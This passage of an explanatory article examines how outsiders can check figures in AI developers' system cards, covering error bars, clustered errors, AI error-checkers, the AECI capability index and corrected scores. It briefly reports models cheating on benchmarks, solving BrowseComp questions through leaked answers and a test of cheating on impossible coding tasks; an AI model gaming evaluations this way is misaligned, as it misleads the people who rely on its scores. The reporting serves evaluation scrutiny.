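The same checklist warns against symmetric error bars that extend to impossible values. In the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic reported a score of 99.99% ± 0.02% on child-safety requests, a range that extends past 100%. The score may still be correct, because the usual formula for error bars is an approximation that is inaccurate near 0% and 100%. Other methods keep the interval between 0% and 100%.

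### Why five attempts are not five observations

The standard error formula assumes that trials are independent, but in many AI tests they aren't. In the Firefox test, the model starts from the same category of crash five times. All five attempts may succeed if that category contains an easy bug, or fail if it contains nothing useful. In either case, the fifth attempt adds little information about how the model would do on other bugs.

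Statisticians call such groups clusters. Miller, who works at Anthropic, recommends a standard error that accounts for them:

SE_clustered = √[ SE² + (1/*n*²) Σ_*c* Σ_*i* Σ_*j*≠*i* (*s*_*ic* − *s̄*)(*s*_*jc* − *s̄*) ]

Here SE is the ordinary standard error, *n* is the total number of trials, *s*_*ic* is the score on trial *i* in cluster *c*, and *s̄* is the overall average. The sum runs over every pair of different trials in the same cluster. If both trials in a pair scored above average, or both scored below, the product of their differences from the average is positive and increases the standard error. If the scores within clusters are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and the result is close to the ordinary standard error.

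For Mythos Preview's 181 successes in 250 trials, the ordinary standard error is

√(0.724 × 0.276/250) ≈ 0.028,

or 2.8 points. At the other extreme, if all five attempts in a category always had the same result, there would really be only 50 observations, and the standard error would be

√(0.724 × 0.276/50) ≈ 0.063,

or 6.3 points. The 95% interval would run from about 67% to 78% in the first case and from 60% to 85% in the second. The right answer is probably somewhere in between, but a reader would need the results for each category to calculate it.

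Clustered standard errors can be much larger than ordinary ones. Miller calculated both for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages of text, the clustered error was 1.34 points and the ordinary one was 0.44. On MGSM, which repeats 250 maths problems in several languages, the figures were 1.62 and 0.86. On RACE-H, a reading test, clustering made little difference. *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for these calculations, argues that evaluators still mostly treat scores as exact measurements and leave out error bars.

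Even the clustered formula may understate the uncertainty in the Firefox test, because the 50 categories aren't independent. Anthropic found that almost every successful run relied on the same two bugs, whichever category the model started from. When Anthropic removed those bugs and reran the test, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. It used four distinct bugs across the two versions of the test.

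The 250 trials are plenty to estimate how often Mythos Preview would succeed on this exact set of bugs, and the second run, with 177 successes instead of 181, supports that. But they are weak evidence of how well it attacks browsers in general, because they cover only a handful of bugs in one browser, and more attempts on the same bugs would not change that.

Two models usually do poorly on the same questions, so the difference between their scores is more certain than it would be if their results were unrelated. Suppose each score has a standard error of 2.8 points. The standard error of the difference would be 4.0 points if the results were unrelated, but 2.8 points if the models' scores on each question had a correlation of 0.5. Overlapping error bars therefore do not show that two models performed equally well. Miller recommends that developers print the difference, its standard error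 and the correlation.

### AI models as checkers

Each of these checks takes a few minutes, but a long system card has thousands of numbers. AI models can do much of the searching. For example, Opus 4.6 flagged the mislabelled honesty charts in the Mythos Preview card. Models have improved quickly at finding errors. *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025) describes an early experiment in which Liu and Shah inserted one error into each of 13 computer science papers, and language models found seven of the 13 errors.

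Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test so far, in *To Err Is Human*. They used GPT-5 to check 2,500 randomly chosen AI papers: 1,600 from the ICLR conference, 500 from NeurIPS and 400 from the journal TMLR. One copy of the model looked for objective mistakes, such as wrong calculations or a mismatch between text and table, and ignored matters of taste. A second copy reviewed each finding and discarded those it classed as false alarms.

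The checker flagged at least one mistake in 99.2% of papers, and an average of 4.66 per paper. The average rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025 for NeurIPS papers, and from 4.1 in 2018 to 5.2 in 2025 for ICLR papers. Most of these mistakes were minor, but the checker marked at least one as potentially substantive in 24% of ICLR papers, 31% of NeurIPS papers and 36% of TMLR papers, meaning it might change a result or mislead a typical reader.

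Bianchi and colleagues reviewed all 316 possible mistakes that the checker had flagged in 60 papers and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. This figure may not apply to all 2,500 papers, because they chose the 60 from those in which the checker had already flagged something substantive. The reviewers had also built the checker, so they could have been generous in borderline cases.

To test how many mistakes the checker missed, the researchers planted 90 in copies of their own papers, and it found 60% of them. If that rate and the share of flagged mistakes that were real held for all papers, an average paper would have about 3.9 real mistakes among those flagged and about 6.5 in total. These estimates are rough because planted mistakes may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

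Bianchi and colleagues state in their abstract that the checker can also propose correct fixes for 75.8% of the identified mistakes, but this figure is too high. According to the body of the paper, the checker proposed fixes for 207 of the 240 confirmed mistakes, and 157 of those fixes were correct. That is 75.8% of the proposed fixes but only 65% of the mistakes. Checking the text against the tables should catch this type of error.

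These results apply only partly to system cards. More than half of the flagged mistakes were in mathematics, such as faulty proofs, and system cards rarely contain such mathematics. Mistakes in tables and figures made up 9.3%. For example, the text of a robotics paper described 500 optimisation steps, while an appendix table listed 1,000. Readers of system cards will have seen similar mismatches.

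About one in six of the reviewed flags was a false alarm, often because software had garbled the text when converting the PDF. In one case it dropped a square root sign, so the checker reported a correct formula as wrong. Tables and charts in system cards seem at least as vulnerable to this. Bianchi and colleagues found such cases easy to recognise from the checker's explanation, so comparing each flag with the original page should catch most of them. Reviewers should make this comparison before sending a developer a list of errors.

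Using several AI models helps find more errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to a range of AI systems. The best system found 71 and the worst found 30, but together they found 93. However, Litvak did not measure false alarms, and combining the systems' reports would also combine their false alarms.

All seven errors that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. This is a serious weakness for checking system cards, since a developer can mislead readers by leaving out a failed test or the number of trials. A person noticed that the Opus 4.5 card was missing a statement about chain-of-thought training, probably only because Anthropic had addressed the subject for earlier models. A checker might do better with a list of what a card should contain.

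Neither arithmetic nor AI can detect a number that is false but consistent with everything around it. Suppose the program that graded the Firefox trials had mistaken ten ordinary crashes for working exploits. The true count would be 171, but Anthropic would still have reported 181 successes and a rate of 72.4%, and every check would pass. Someone who invented a result could also pass every check by choosing a whole number of successes and calculating everything else from it. Medical researchers who obtain patient-level data can look for suspicious patterns in individual records, but a system card usually gives only the averages.

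## Can data be recovered from a chart and a capability index recomputed?

Developers often publish a result only as a chart. In the April 2026 card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic introduced the AECI, its composite capability index, with a chart of its models' scores over time, but didn't print the scores in the text. The chart supported the claim that Anthropic's models had begun to improve faster. Outsiders had good reason to want the scores, because one of the thresholds in the company's safety policy concerns AI that speeds up AI research enough to fit two years of progress into one. They can recover most of the scores from the chart, but redoing the calculation behind them is much harder.

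### Reading values off a chart

Digitising means recovering numbers from a published chart. A person can do it with an image editor, and specialised software makes it faster.

The work starts with calibrating each axis, which takes two marks with known values. Suppose that on the vertical axis of a chart the mark for 130 is 800 pixels from the top of the image and the mark for 160 is 200 pixels from the top. Then 600 pixels cover 30 points, and each pixel is worth 0.05 points. A dot whose centre is 180 pixels from the top is 20 pixels above the 160 mark, so its value is 161. In general, if pixels *p*₁ and *p*₂ have the values *v*₁ and *v*₂, a dot at pixel *p* has the value

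*v* = *v*₁ + (*p* − *p*₁)(*v*₂ − *v*₁)/(*p*₂ − *p*₁).

The same formula works for a horizontal axis of dates.

On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal ratios, so the checker applies the formula to the logarithms of the values and converts the result back. Skipping this step is probably the easiest way to get a badly wrong number from a good chart. For example, if 1 hour is at pixel 800 and 100 hours is at pixel 200, a dot at pixel 500 represents 10 hours, but applying the formula without logarithms would give 50.5.

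Log axes are the right choice for some questions, although they can seem deceptive because they make a large gap between two high values look small. A quantity that doubles every few months forms a straight line on a log axis, so readers can see whether its growth rate has changed. Small early values also stay visible beside large recent ones. Bars are a poor fit because a log axis has no zero, so their length depends on where the designer chose to start them.

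After calibrating the axes, the checker finds the centre of each dot (or the top edge of each bar) and matches it to a model. Overlapping dots and thick error bars make this harder. Some PDFs store charts as drawing instructions instead of images, which lets the checker extract the coordinates with almost no error.

The last step is to estimate the reading error. If the checker could misplace a dot by two pixels, the reading could be off by 0.1 points on the axis above, or by about 1.5% of the value on the log axis. A second person can repeat the readings independently, which is good practice in meta-analysis, where data often has to be read from charts. Better still, the checker can read a few points whose values also appear in the text and compare the two.

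### How the index scores a model

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind the index. Epoch AI uses the method for its public Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and Anthropic adapted Epoch's version. The two indices had the same name in the first edition of the Mythos Preview card, but Anthropic renamed its own the next day to avoid confusion.

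The method solves a practical problem. Developers test different models on different benchmarks, and a benchmark stops being useful once every new model gets nearly everything right. Ho and colleagues borrowed a technique from educational testing, item response theory, which can compare students who sat different exams. It gives each model *m* a capability *C*_*m* and each benchmark *b* a difficulty *D*_*b* on the same scale, and predicts the model's score as

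score(*m*, *b*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*α*_*b*(*C*_*m* − *D*_*b*))).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope *α*_*b* controls how quickly the expected score rises with capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. A model needs about 35 more points of capability to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, but about 13 on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21.

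A program finds the capabilities and difficulties by searching for the values that best predict all the known scores at once. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores to fit values for 179 models and 38 benchmarks. The scores covered about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark, and the fit took a few seconds. They published their code, so anyone can repeat the fit. Epoch AI now uses a more elaborate statistical model based on the same equation.

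Very high benchmark scores are imprecise measures of capability. On WeirdML, a rise from 50% to 51% corresponds to half a point on the index, while a rise from 97% to 98% corresponds to about five. Near the top of the scale, a single question could move a model several points. Anthropic found that most of its benchmarks were below Mythos Preview's level, which made that model's score especially uncertain.

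To estimate the uncertainty, Anthropic refits the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks, and reports the range that holds 95% of the results. These intervals are probably too narrow, because any two of the random subsets share most of their benchmarks. The effect is easy to calculate for a simple average of *n* benchmarks whose scores have a standard deviation *s*. The averages of the 80% subsets have a standard deviation of

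√[(*s*²/0.8*n*) × (1 − 0.8)] = 0.5*s*/√*n*,

which is half the usual standard error of *s*/√*n*. The AECI isn't a simple average, but something similar should apply if the benchmarks are a sample of those that Anthropic could reasonably have used. Doubling the distances would change the interval for Mythos 5 from 157–165 to about 153–169.

### The wrong Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The scores alone do not determine the index's zero or unit. Halving every capability and difficulty while doubling every slope leaves the predicted scores unchanged, and so does adding ten points to every capability and difficulty. Ho and colleagues therefore had to choose a zero and a unit, and used an old benchmark, WinoGrande, to set them. On their scale, GPT-5 scored 2.65.

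Epoch AI fixes the public scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, then adjusts every other model's score to match. Both names are ambiguous. GPT-5, for example, can run at different levels of reasoning effort. Epoch's launch note, *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, lists GPT-5 (medium) as the reference model, but a table in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* shows GPT-5 (high) at exactly 150.00, with no interval. Anyone rebuilding the index needs to know which version to use. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, an outside refit, used the medium version.

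Anthropic released two models named Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one in June 2024 and a better one in October. In *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a statistical consultant who had worked with both Epoch AI and METR reported that Anthropic had set the October model to 130 in the Mythos Preview chart, whereas Epoch sets the June model to 130. Anthropic fixed this in its next card, for Opus 4.7, and the consultant extracted all the values from that chart. The later card for Opus 5 avoids the ambiguity by labelling the reference model "Claude Sonnet 3.5 (June 2024)".

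The values in Ho and colleagues allow a rough estimate of the error's effect. On their scale, the June Sonnet scored 1.81, the October model 1.97 and GPT-5 2.65. If Anthropic also kept GPT-5 at 150, the correct scale has 20/(2.65 − 1.81) = 23.8 index points per unit, and the mistaken one has 20/(2.65 − 1.97) = 29.4. The error would have enlarged every difference between scores by about 24%. A model whose correct score was 160 would have appeared at about 162.4, and the June Sonnet would have appeared at about 125.3 instead of 130.

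The stretching also makes progress look faster in points per year. Anthropic's trend before Mythos Preview had a slope of about 15.7 points a year on the first chart and about 13.6 for the same period in the Opus 4.7 card. The first slope is steeper, as expected, but by a factor of 1.15 rather than the estimated 1.24. An exact match would be surprising because Anthropic's data differ from Epoch's and each new card includes a new fit.

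The error did not affect Anthropic's conclusion from the chart, because that conclusion depended on the ratio between two slopes. If a mistake multiplies every score by *a* and adds *c*, slopes of *b*₁ and *b*₂ become *ab*₁ and *ab*₂, and their ratio is still *b*₂/*b*₁. Similarly, Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that the absolute slope of the index is meaningless but that a change in slope shows faster or slower progress.

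### Measuring a change of speed

To test for acceleration, Anthropic took the highest score for each of its models and kept only the models that beat all earlier ones. It split these scores at a breakpoint date, fitted a straight line to each side, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. It repeated this with breakpoints at each of the three models before Mythos Preview, and the ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3.

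Readers can recompute the two extreme ratios. With the break at Opus 4.5, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, and 28.8/15.5 = 1.86. With the break at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, and 67.4/15.7 = 4.29. Both match the printed ratios within rounding.

The range matters because Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress. The ratio is just below two with one reasonable breakpoint and above four with another. Anthropic did not base its decision on the ratio. It concluded that people, not AI, had produced the gains, based on interviews with the researchers involved and other evidence, including a staff survey. It described the interviews as its most direct evidence but shared details of the research only with outside reviewers, so readers who recompute the ratio still cannot check Anthropic's reason for setting it aside.

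The ratio also depends heavily on a single model. With the break at Opus 4.6, the later line is based on only two models, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, which came out 61 days apart. Converting the difference between them to a yearly slope multiplies any error by about six. In a later card, Anthropic gave an interval of about 3.3 points either way for its best Mythos Preview snapshot. If the interval for Opus 4.6 was as wide and the errors were independent, the 95% interval for the slope would extend about 28 points a year in each direction. The errors are probably correlated, since both models were scored on many of the same tests, and that would narrow the interval.

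Ho and colleagues, who proposed this kind of test, tried it on simulated histories in which progress never sped up. The test falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of them on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise in the data and the length of the record. They recommend the test as a prompt for further investigation. On their real data, it detected a break in April 2024 with a slope ratio of 1.95, just under their cutoff of two.

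Anthropic guarded against this problem by refitting the index as of each earlier release date, to see whether every model had looked like a break when it was released. This is a good check, but Anthropic did not publish the results.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to public data, including a straight line, a line with one break and several that bend upwards, and compared how well each predicted later models from earlier ones. Three of its four measures of progress showed acceleration, while the fourth, based on WeirdML, did not. For those three, the best fit was a pair of lines, one for models that reason at length before answering and one for models that don't. Reasoning models started higher and improved about two to three times as fast. Several other curves fitted nearly as well, so Epoch could not settle on a precise growth rate.

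The break Epoch found dates from the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, well before Mythos Preview. Anthropic describes its own frontier as a single straight line from Claude 3 Opus to Opus 4.6. Both may be right, since Epoch's data cover several companies. But the difference shows how much the apparent date of an acceleration depends on which models and curves someone chooses.

The next model's score was better evidence than any choice of breakpoint. If progress had continued at 67.4 points a year, Mythos 5 should have scored almost 12 points more than Mythos Preview, or 9 to 10 after allowing for the mistaken scale. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5, published 63 days later, put it only 2.38 points above the best Mythos Preview snapshot. That is 13.8 points a year, almost the same as the old trend. The intervals are too wide to read much into the close match, but they leave little support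 for a rate of 67.4. Anthropic interpreted the result as a one-off jump followed by progress at the earlier speed, which seems the most natural reading. Opus 5 later scored 162.1, above the old trend and level with Mythos 5. It was the first Opus model to do so, and Anthropic called the picture "not conclusive".

### Eight points or eleven?

The steeper slope, 67.4 points a year, does not seem to fit the chart it came from. Opus 4.6 came out on February 5 and Mythos Preview on April 7, so the index would rise by 67.4 × 61/365 = 11.3 points between those dates. A reader who judged the dots by eye put Opus 4.6 at about 153 and Mythos Preview at about 161, a difference of 8 points. That would mean a slope of 48 points a year and a ratio of about 3.

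Someone reading the chart by eye could easily be wrong by half a point on each dot, and perhaps by a full point, but an error of more than three points seems unlikely. Anthropic's figures also support a difference of about 8 points. In the Opus 4.7 card, Anthropic put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the earlier trend. That trend rises by about 2.3 points in 61 days, so Mythos Preview was about 8.1 points above where the trend stood when Opus 4.6 came out.

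The other slope, 28.8, gives a further check if it comes from an ordinary least-squares line through Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview at their release dates. If Mythos Preview scored 8 points above Opus 4.6, then Opus 4.6 must have scored about 2.8 points above Opus 4.5, close to what the old trend would predict. If the difference was 11.3 points, Opus 4.6 must have scored slightly below Opus 4.5 and would not have been in the analysis, because Anthropic left out models that failed to beat their predecessors.

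The slope of 67.4 has several possible explanations. Anthropic may have placed the models at dates other than their public releases. A shift of 18 days would be enough, because a rise of 8 points takes 43 days at that slope. Anthropic may also have forced the two lines to meet, so that the later line starts from the earlier line's value on February 5 instead of Opus 4.6's score. This would explain the whole gap if Opus 4.6 was about three points above the earlier line, although Anthropic described that trend as steady. Or the reader may have taken the scores from a later chart with the corrected scale, on which 11.3 points shrink to about 9.

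None of these explanations is clearly right, and two of them could both be true. The gap does not change the conclusion much, because a ratio of 3 is still above 2 and within Anthropic's published range. If Anthropic published the plotted dates and scores and described how it joined the lines, anyone could settle the question in a few minutes.

### Predicting how long a task a model can do

The statistician extracted the values from the Opus 4.7 chart to make a forecast. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task it can complete, based on how long a skilled person would need. A model with a 50% time horizon of ten hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people ten hours. The 80% horizon is shorter because the model has to succeed more often.

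Ho and colleagues had earlier found that the public index predicts time horizons well. They fitted the relationship on about 60% of the models with METR results, tested it on the rest, and got an *R*² (the share of the variation that a formula accounts for) of 0.85. The statistician did the same with Anthropic's models, fitting the logarithm of the time horizon to a straight line in the AECI. For the 50% horizon, *R*² was above 0.99. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a few points that all rise steadily over time will nearly always lie close to some line.

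In May 2026, Anthropic published new values in the Opus 4.8 card. It calculated the new model's score from 11 evaluations, compared with 25 for earlier launches, and printed scores based on the smaller set for three models. The statistician took this to mean that Anthropic had recalculated every score on the chart, and redid the forecast in *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*.

| Model | AECI on 11 evaluations | First forecast (50% / 80%) | Revised forecast (50% / 80%) |
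|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 154.1 | 18.8 / 2.6 hours | 15.4 / 2.2 hours |
| Opus 4.8 | 155.5 | none | 20.0 / 2.8 hours |
| Mythos Preview (launch version) | 158.3 | 40.3 / 5.5 hours | 33.8 / 4.6 hours |

The printed scores offer a way to test the digitising. If the forecasts lie on an exponential curve, the values for Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview determine its growth rate:

ln(33.8/15.4)/(158.3 − 154.1) = 0.187 per point.

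The same curve gives 15.4 × e^(0.187 × 1.4) = 20.0 hours for Opus 4.8, which matches the statistician's forecast. So the extracted values must have been within about a tenth of a point of the printed ones, at least relative to each other. The match would be weaker evidence that the extraction was accurate if the statistician used the printed scores for these three models. According to a footnote in the post, Claude did the extraction.

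The underlying scores can change even when a chart is digitised accurately. Mythos Preview's predicted 50% horizon fell by 6.5 hours when Anthropic used a different set of evaluations, although the model itself had not changed. Each evaluation also counts for more when there are fewer of them. If evaluations were random draws, going from 25 to 11 would multiply the standard error by √(25/11), or about 1.5.

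Small differences in the index produce large differences in hours. The interval that Anthropic later gave for its best Mythos Preview snapshot runs from 2.7 points below the estimate to 3.9 above it. Applying that interval to the revised forecast gives a range of about 20 to 70 hours, not counting error in the fitted line.

METR could not test the 50% forecast. Its longest task takes a person 30 hours and very few take more than 16, so it reported only that Mythos Preview's 50% horizon was above 16 hours. It measured an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes, much shorter than the 5.5 hours in the first forecast. Some readers concluded that the model was less of an advance than Anthropic's index had suggested.

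The statistician disagreed, because METR had tested an early version from February or March, while the AECI score belonged to the version that Anthropic launched on April 7. The UK's AI Security Institute had found a substantial gap between an early and a launch version on some of its cybersecurity tests, and the statistician thought it plausible that their programming ability also differed.

This is a reasonable explanation, but METR's result may not need one. On the revised figures, the 80% forecast falls from 4.6 hours to about 2.9 at the lower end of the AECI interval, so a result of 3.1 hours would not be surprising even for the launch version. To test the forecast properly, METR would have to run the launch version.

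### Converting the scores to the public scale

The AECI chart contains only Anthropic's models, so it does not show how Mythos Preview compares with models from OpenAI or Google. The technology writer Ramez Naam tried to make that comparison by converting Anthropic's scores to the public ECI scale, reportedly with help from Claude Opus. On the converted chart, Mythos Preview looked much less exceptional.

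One reader contrasted the two charts as if they were separate measurements. In this reader's account, the public index showed Mythos Preview on trend, while Anthropic's index showed it about six months of progress ahead of its predecessor after only two months. Another reader pointed out that both charts used the same scores from Anthropic. A third suspected that Claude had made mistakes, because most of the converted scores matched Epoch's published ones but the score for Claude 3 Opus did not.

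The second reader was right about the evidence, because a conversion contains no new test results and so cannot confirm or refute Anthropic's measurement. If Naam used a straight-line conversion, it could not have changed the slope ratio among Anthropic's models either, for the same reason that the Sonnet error did not. The conversion can change the comparison, though, because a jump that is large by Anthropic's standards may only bring the company level with a faster industry-wide trend. "On trend" and "six months of progress in two" could then both be true, since they refer to different trends.

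The converted scores may not be accurate. The usual method fits a line to the scores of models that appear in both indices, then uses it to convert one index's scores to the other's scale. This works well if the two sets of benchmarks rank and space the models similarly. If they don't, some models' converted scores will differ from their public scores even when nobody has made a mistake, so the mismatch for Claude 3 Opus could be an error by Claude or a real difference between the indices. Anthropic warned against direct comparison because only a few models and evaluations connect its internal data to the public data.

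### What requires the private scores

A reader who has digitised the chart can recalculate the slope ratio, which needs only a date and a score for each model. The reader can also try other breakpoints, or leave out a model to see how much the ratio changes.

A reader can also use the chart in the Mythos Preview card to partly check the scores themselves. For a few benchmarks, Anthropic drew a bar showing which AECI corresponds to scores of 25%, 50% and 75%. The 50% mark is the benchmark's difficulty, and the distance between the 25% and 75% marks is 2 ln 3/*α*, or about 2.2 divided by the slope *α*. If a bar runs from 140 to 150 with its 50% mark at 145, the slope is 0.22, and a model that scores 90% on the benchmark should have an AECI of about 155. A reader could repeat this for every benchmark on the chart that also has a printed score, to see whether the model's overall AECI is plausible.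 The results would not agree exactly, because the AECI combines many benchmarks and a model can be unusually good at one of them.

A reader can't recompute the AECI from scratch without Anthropic's data. The Mythos Preview card describes a dataset of about 300 models, most of them from Epoch's public collection, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. A reader can download the public part and fit the same equation, but the result will be Epoch's index, not Anthropic's.

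The missing scores matter because the choice of benchmarks affects the result. Anthropic called this choice its greatest source of uncertainty and said another reasonable selection could make Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker. It used the capability benchmarks it regularly tracks, which avoids choosing them to suit a particular result, but a company tends to track what it is trying to improve. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. An index with many programming tests would therefore favour Claude models over their competitors, and could exaggerate progress from one Claude model to the next if programming was improving fastest.

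Similar benchmarks can also distort the index. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two halves would double its influence, although the questions would be the same. Some of the hundreds of internal benchmarks are presumably very similar. Anthropic reported that the slope ratio stayed fairly stable when it removed whole families of benchmarks, but readers cannot repeat that test or see how much the ratio changed.

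The public index includes some scores that developers reported themselves, and they may have published only the flattering ones. Epoch AI tries to offset this by running many tests itself and by using results from independent leaderboards, which publish scores whether they are good or bad. Nobody outside Anthropic does an equivalent check on the internal part of the AECI.

Outsiders also cannot explain the differences between cards. The Opus 4.8 score rested on 11 evaluations, the Mythos 5 score on 67 and the Opus 5 score on 40. Anthropic did not list the 11 or say why it used so few. It says that later changes to older scores are well within its error bars, which is true of the scores it has printed. But outsiders would need the table of scores behind each version of the index to separate the effects of new data, a smaller set of evaluations and the corrected reference model. The tables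 could omit the test questions and the names of the private benchmarks, because the equation uses only the scores.

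## What does comparing a developer's documents with one another reveal?

Other figures besides the AECI also change from one Anthropic document to the next, and readers can find these changes without special access. Viewers of OpenAI's GPT-5 livestream could see that a bar in a chart did not match its label, but they needed the launch post to learn which was wrong.

A simple method is to keep a table with one row for each model, benchmark, setting and date. The setting covers anything in the harness that could move the score, and the date is that of the edition. The checker sorts the rows by model and benchmark and marks every value that changes. A few rows for Anthropic's models would look like this:

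| Model | Test | Setting | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | BrowseComp | One agent | February 17, 2026 | 74.72% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | BrowseComp | One agent | March 6, 2026 | 74.01% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | BrowseComp | Several agents | February 17, 2026 | 82.62% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | BrowseComp | Several agents | March 6, 2026 | 82.07% |
| Opus 4.6 | Kernel task | Standard scaffold | April 7, 2026 | 190× |
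| Opus 4.6 | Kernel task | Experimental scaffold | April 7, 2026 | 427× |
| Mythos Preview | Firefox exploits | No safeguards | April 2026 | 72.4% |
| Mythos Preview | Firefox exploits | No safeguards | May 2026 | 70.8% |

The next step is to work out why each figure changed. The developer may have corrected a mistake, changed the harness, tested a different snapshot or redefined what it was measuring. It may also have rerun the test and got a slightly different result by chance. That probably happened with the Firefox rates, which differ by less than one standard error.

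The kernel task, in which a model tries to make low-level code run faster, shows why the setting needs its own column. Anthropic treats a 200-fold speed-up as equivalent to eight hours of skilled human work and a 300-fold speed-up as equivalent to 40 hours. Opus 4.6 fell short of the eight-hour mark and did worse than the older Opus 4.5 with the standard scaffold (the software that lets a model work as an agent), but it passed the 40-hour mark with an experimental scaffold.

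Changes of snapshot are harder to spot, because developers often don't name the snapshot they tested. In the Sonnet 4.6 card, Anthropic wrote that most results came from the deployed model but that many dangerous-capability tests used whichever snapshot scored highest. The highest of several scores tends to be too high. With five equally capable snapshots and a standard error of 2.5 points, it would be about 2.9 points above the true value on average. If the developer then tested only the final model for its next card, the score could drop by that much with no loss of ability.

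### Corrected scores and dropped tests

In May 2025 Anthropic published a card for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 with the wrong figures for Impossible Tasks, a test of whether a model cheats on coding problems that have no honest solution. Anthropic edited the card in July to add a footnote and tidy some punctuation, but left the wrong figures in place. It printed the right figures on August 5, in an addendum for the next model, Opus 4.1, but did not correct the original card until September 2. During those four weeks, anyone comparing the two documents could have noticed the discrepancy. The changelog entry for the correction gives neither the old figures nor the new ones, so readers need an old copy of the card to see how large the error was.

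Sonnet 4.6's BrowseComp scores fell, as Opus 4.6's had, because Anthropic got better at detecting cheating. In the single-agent test, Anthropic found nine more questions that the model had solved in an unintended way and marked them wrong. Nine of the benchmark's 1,266 questions is 0.71 percentage points, exactly the size of the drop.

The figures for the multi-agent correction differ by one question. Anthropic flagged 11 questions, blocked the pages with leaked answers and reran the questions, and the model still got five right. The score should have fallen by six questions, or 0.47 points, but it fell by 0.55 points, which corresponds to seven questions (from 1,046 correct to 1,039). Anthropic may have miscounted, or one more answer may have changed in the rerun.

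The two corrections also use different methods. The multi-agent correction relied on a rerun, while the single-agent correction marked all nine answers wrong, which assumes that the model would have failed every one without the leaks. If it had got the same share right as in the multi-agent rerun, it would have got about four right and scored about 74.3%. Anthropic rechecked only the best-scoring single-agent setup, so results for other setups in the same card may still include some cheating.

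Scores on Cybench, a set of challenges from hacking competitions, moved the other way. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic warned that its results might not match earlier ones because it had found successful attacks that its grading had marked as failures. The mistake had made older models look less dangerous than they were, which is the worse kind of error in a test of dangerous abilities. It probably changed no decision, since the test had become too easy to be useful. Mythos Preview solved all 35 challenges that Anthropic ran, on all ten attempts at each. Anthropic put the warning in a chart caption and left out the old scores, so a reader has to find the earlier cards to see how much changed.

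In the same card, Anthropic reported that the harness for its AI research tests had limited models to 200,000 tokens of context (the text a model can consider at once), even when they could handle a million. It reran Opus 4.6 with a corrected harness, printed the new scores and said that its earlier conclusions still held. Again, it did not print the old scores beside the new ones.

Developers sometimes stop reporting a test they relied on earlier. In February 2026, when Anthropic argued that Sonnet 4.6 fell short of its threshold for the most serious biological and chemical risks, it named one test, a set of short computational biology tasks. In April Anthropic dropped that test because of "new concerns with task specifications and scorer implementations", and added that the tests it had dropped had played only a very limited role in earlier assessments. That claim is hard to reconcile with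 the February card, although Anthropic had also relied there on Sonnet 4.6 scoring below earlier models on every test of this kind. Anthropic did announce the omission and give a reason, unlike researchers who practise outcome switching in medical trials.

### The Sonnet 5 launch chart

Anthropic released Sonnet 5 on June 30, 2026, with a chart of BrowseComp scores against cost. In the first version, Sonnet 5 trailed the larger Opus 4.8. Anthropic replaced the chart the same day. It explained in a dated note under the launch post that the original used "a simpler methodology" than its usual one and so underestimated the model. The new chart followed the method in the system card, which let the model use up to ten million tokens, compress its earlier work to make room for more, and write code to operate its tools.

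The Decoder updated *Anthropic's new Claude Sonnet 5 closes the gap to Opus model series* (2026) the next day to reflect the replacement. According to the update, Sonnet 5 was now roughly level with Opus 4.8 and further ahead of Sonnet 4.6 than before. The update left open whether the model was a better deal if it used more tokens to reach that performance.

The software developer Vincent Schmalbach reported in *Anthropic Changed the Sonnet 5 Chart After It Made Sonnet Look Bad* that the cost axis ended at about $10 on the old chart and ran to $50 on the new one. He argued that Anthropic should have published both charts, both data tables, the exact difference in method and a dated note, rather than leaving readers to compare screenshots.

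Anthropic supplied the dated note and a one-sentence account of the method. Schmalbach's suggestion that Anthropic tampered with the evidence goes further than the known facts support. The system card is dated the day of the launch, so if its first edition describes the longer method, Anthropic had chosen that method before anyone complained. That edition is still on Anthropic's server, and readers can compare it with the new chart.

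Schmalbach is right that the old chart should have stayed available. Models score higher with a larger token budget, so both charts may be accurate for different settings, and a customer who would never use ten million tokens on one question might find the old one more useful. The charts also depend on prices. Anthropic had planned to raise Sonnet 5's price by 50% on September 1, which would have made any chart based on the launch price out of date, but it cancelled the increase in August.

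Anthropic fixed this launch chart, which made its product look worse than it was, within a day. It took four weeks to fix the Impossible Tasks figures after publishing the right ones elsewhere. The difference could reflect a habit of checking unflattering results more carefully, but two cases are far too few to tell. It could also arise because far more people look at a launch chart than read a table about cheating.

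### The reworded CB-2 threshold

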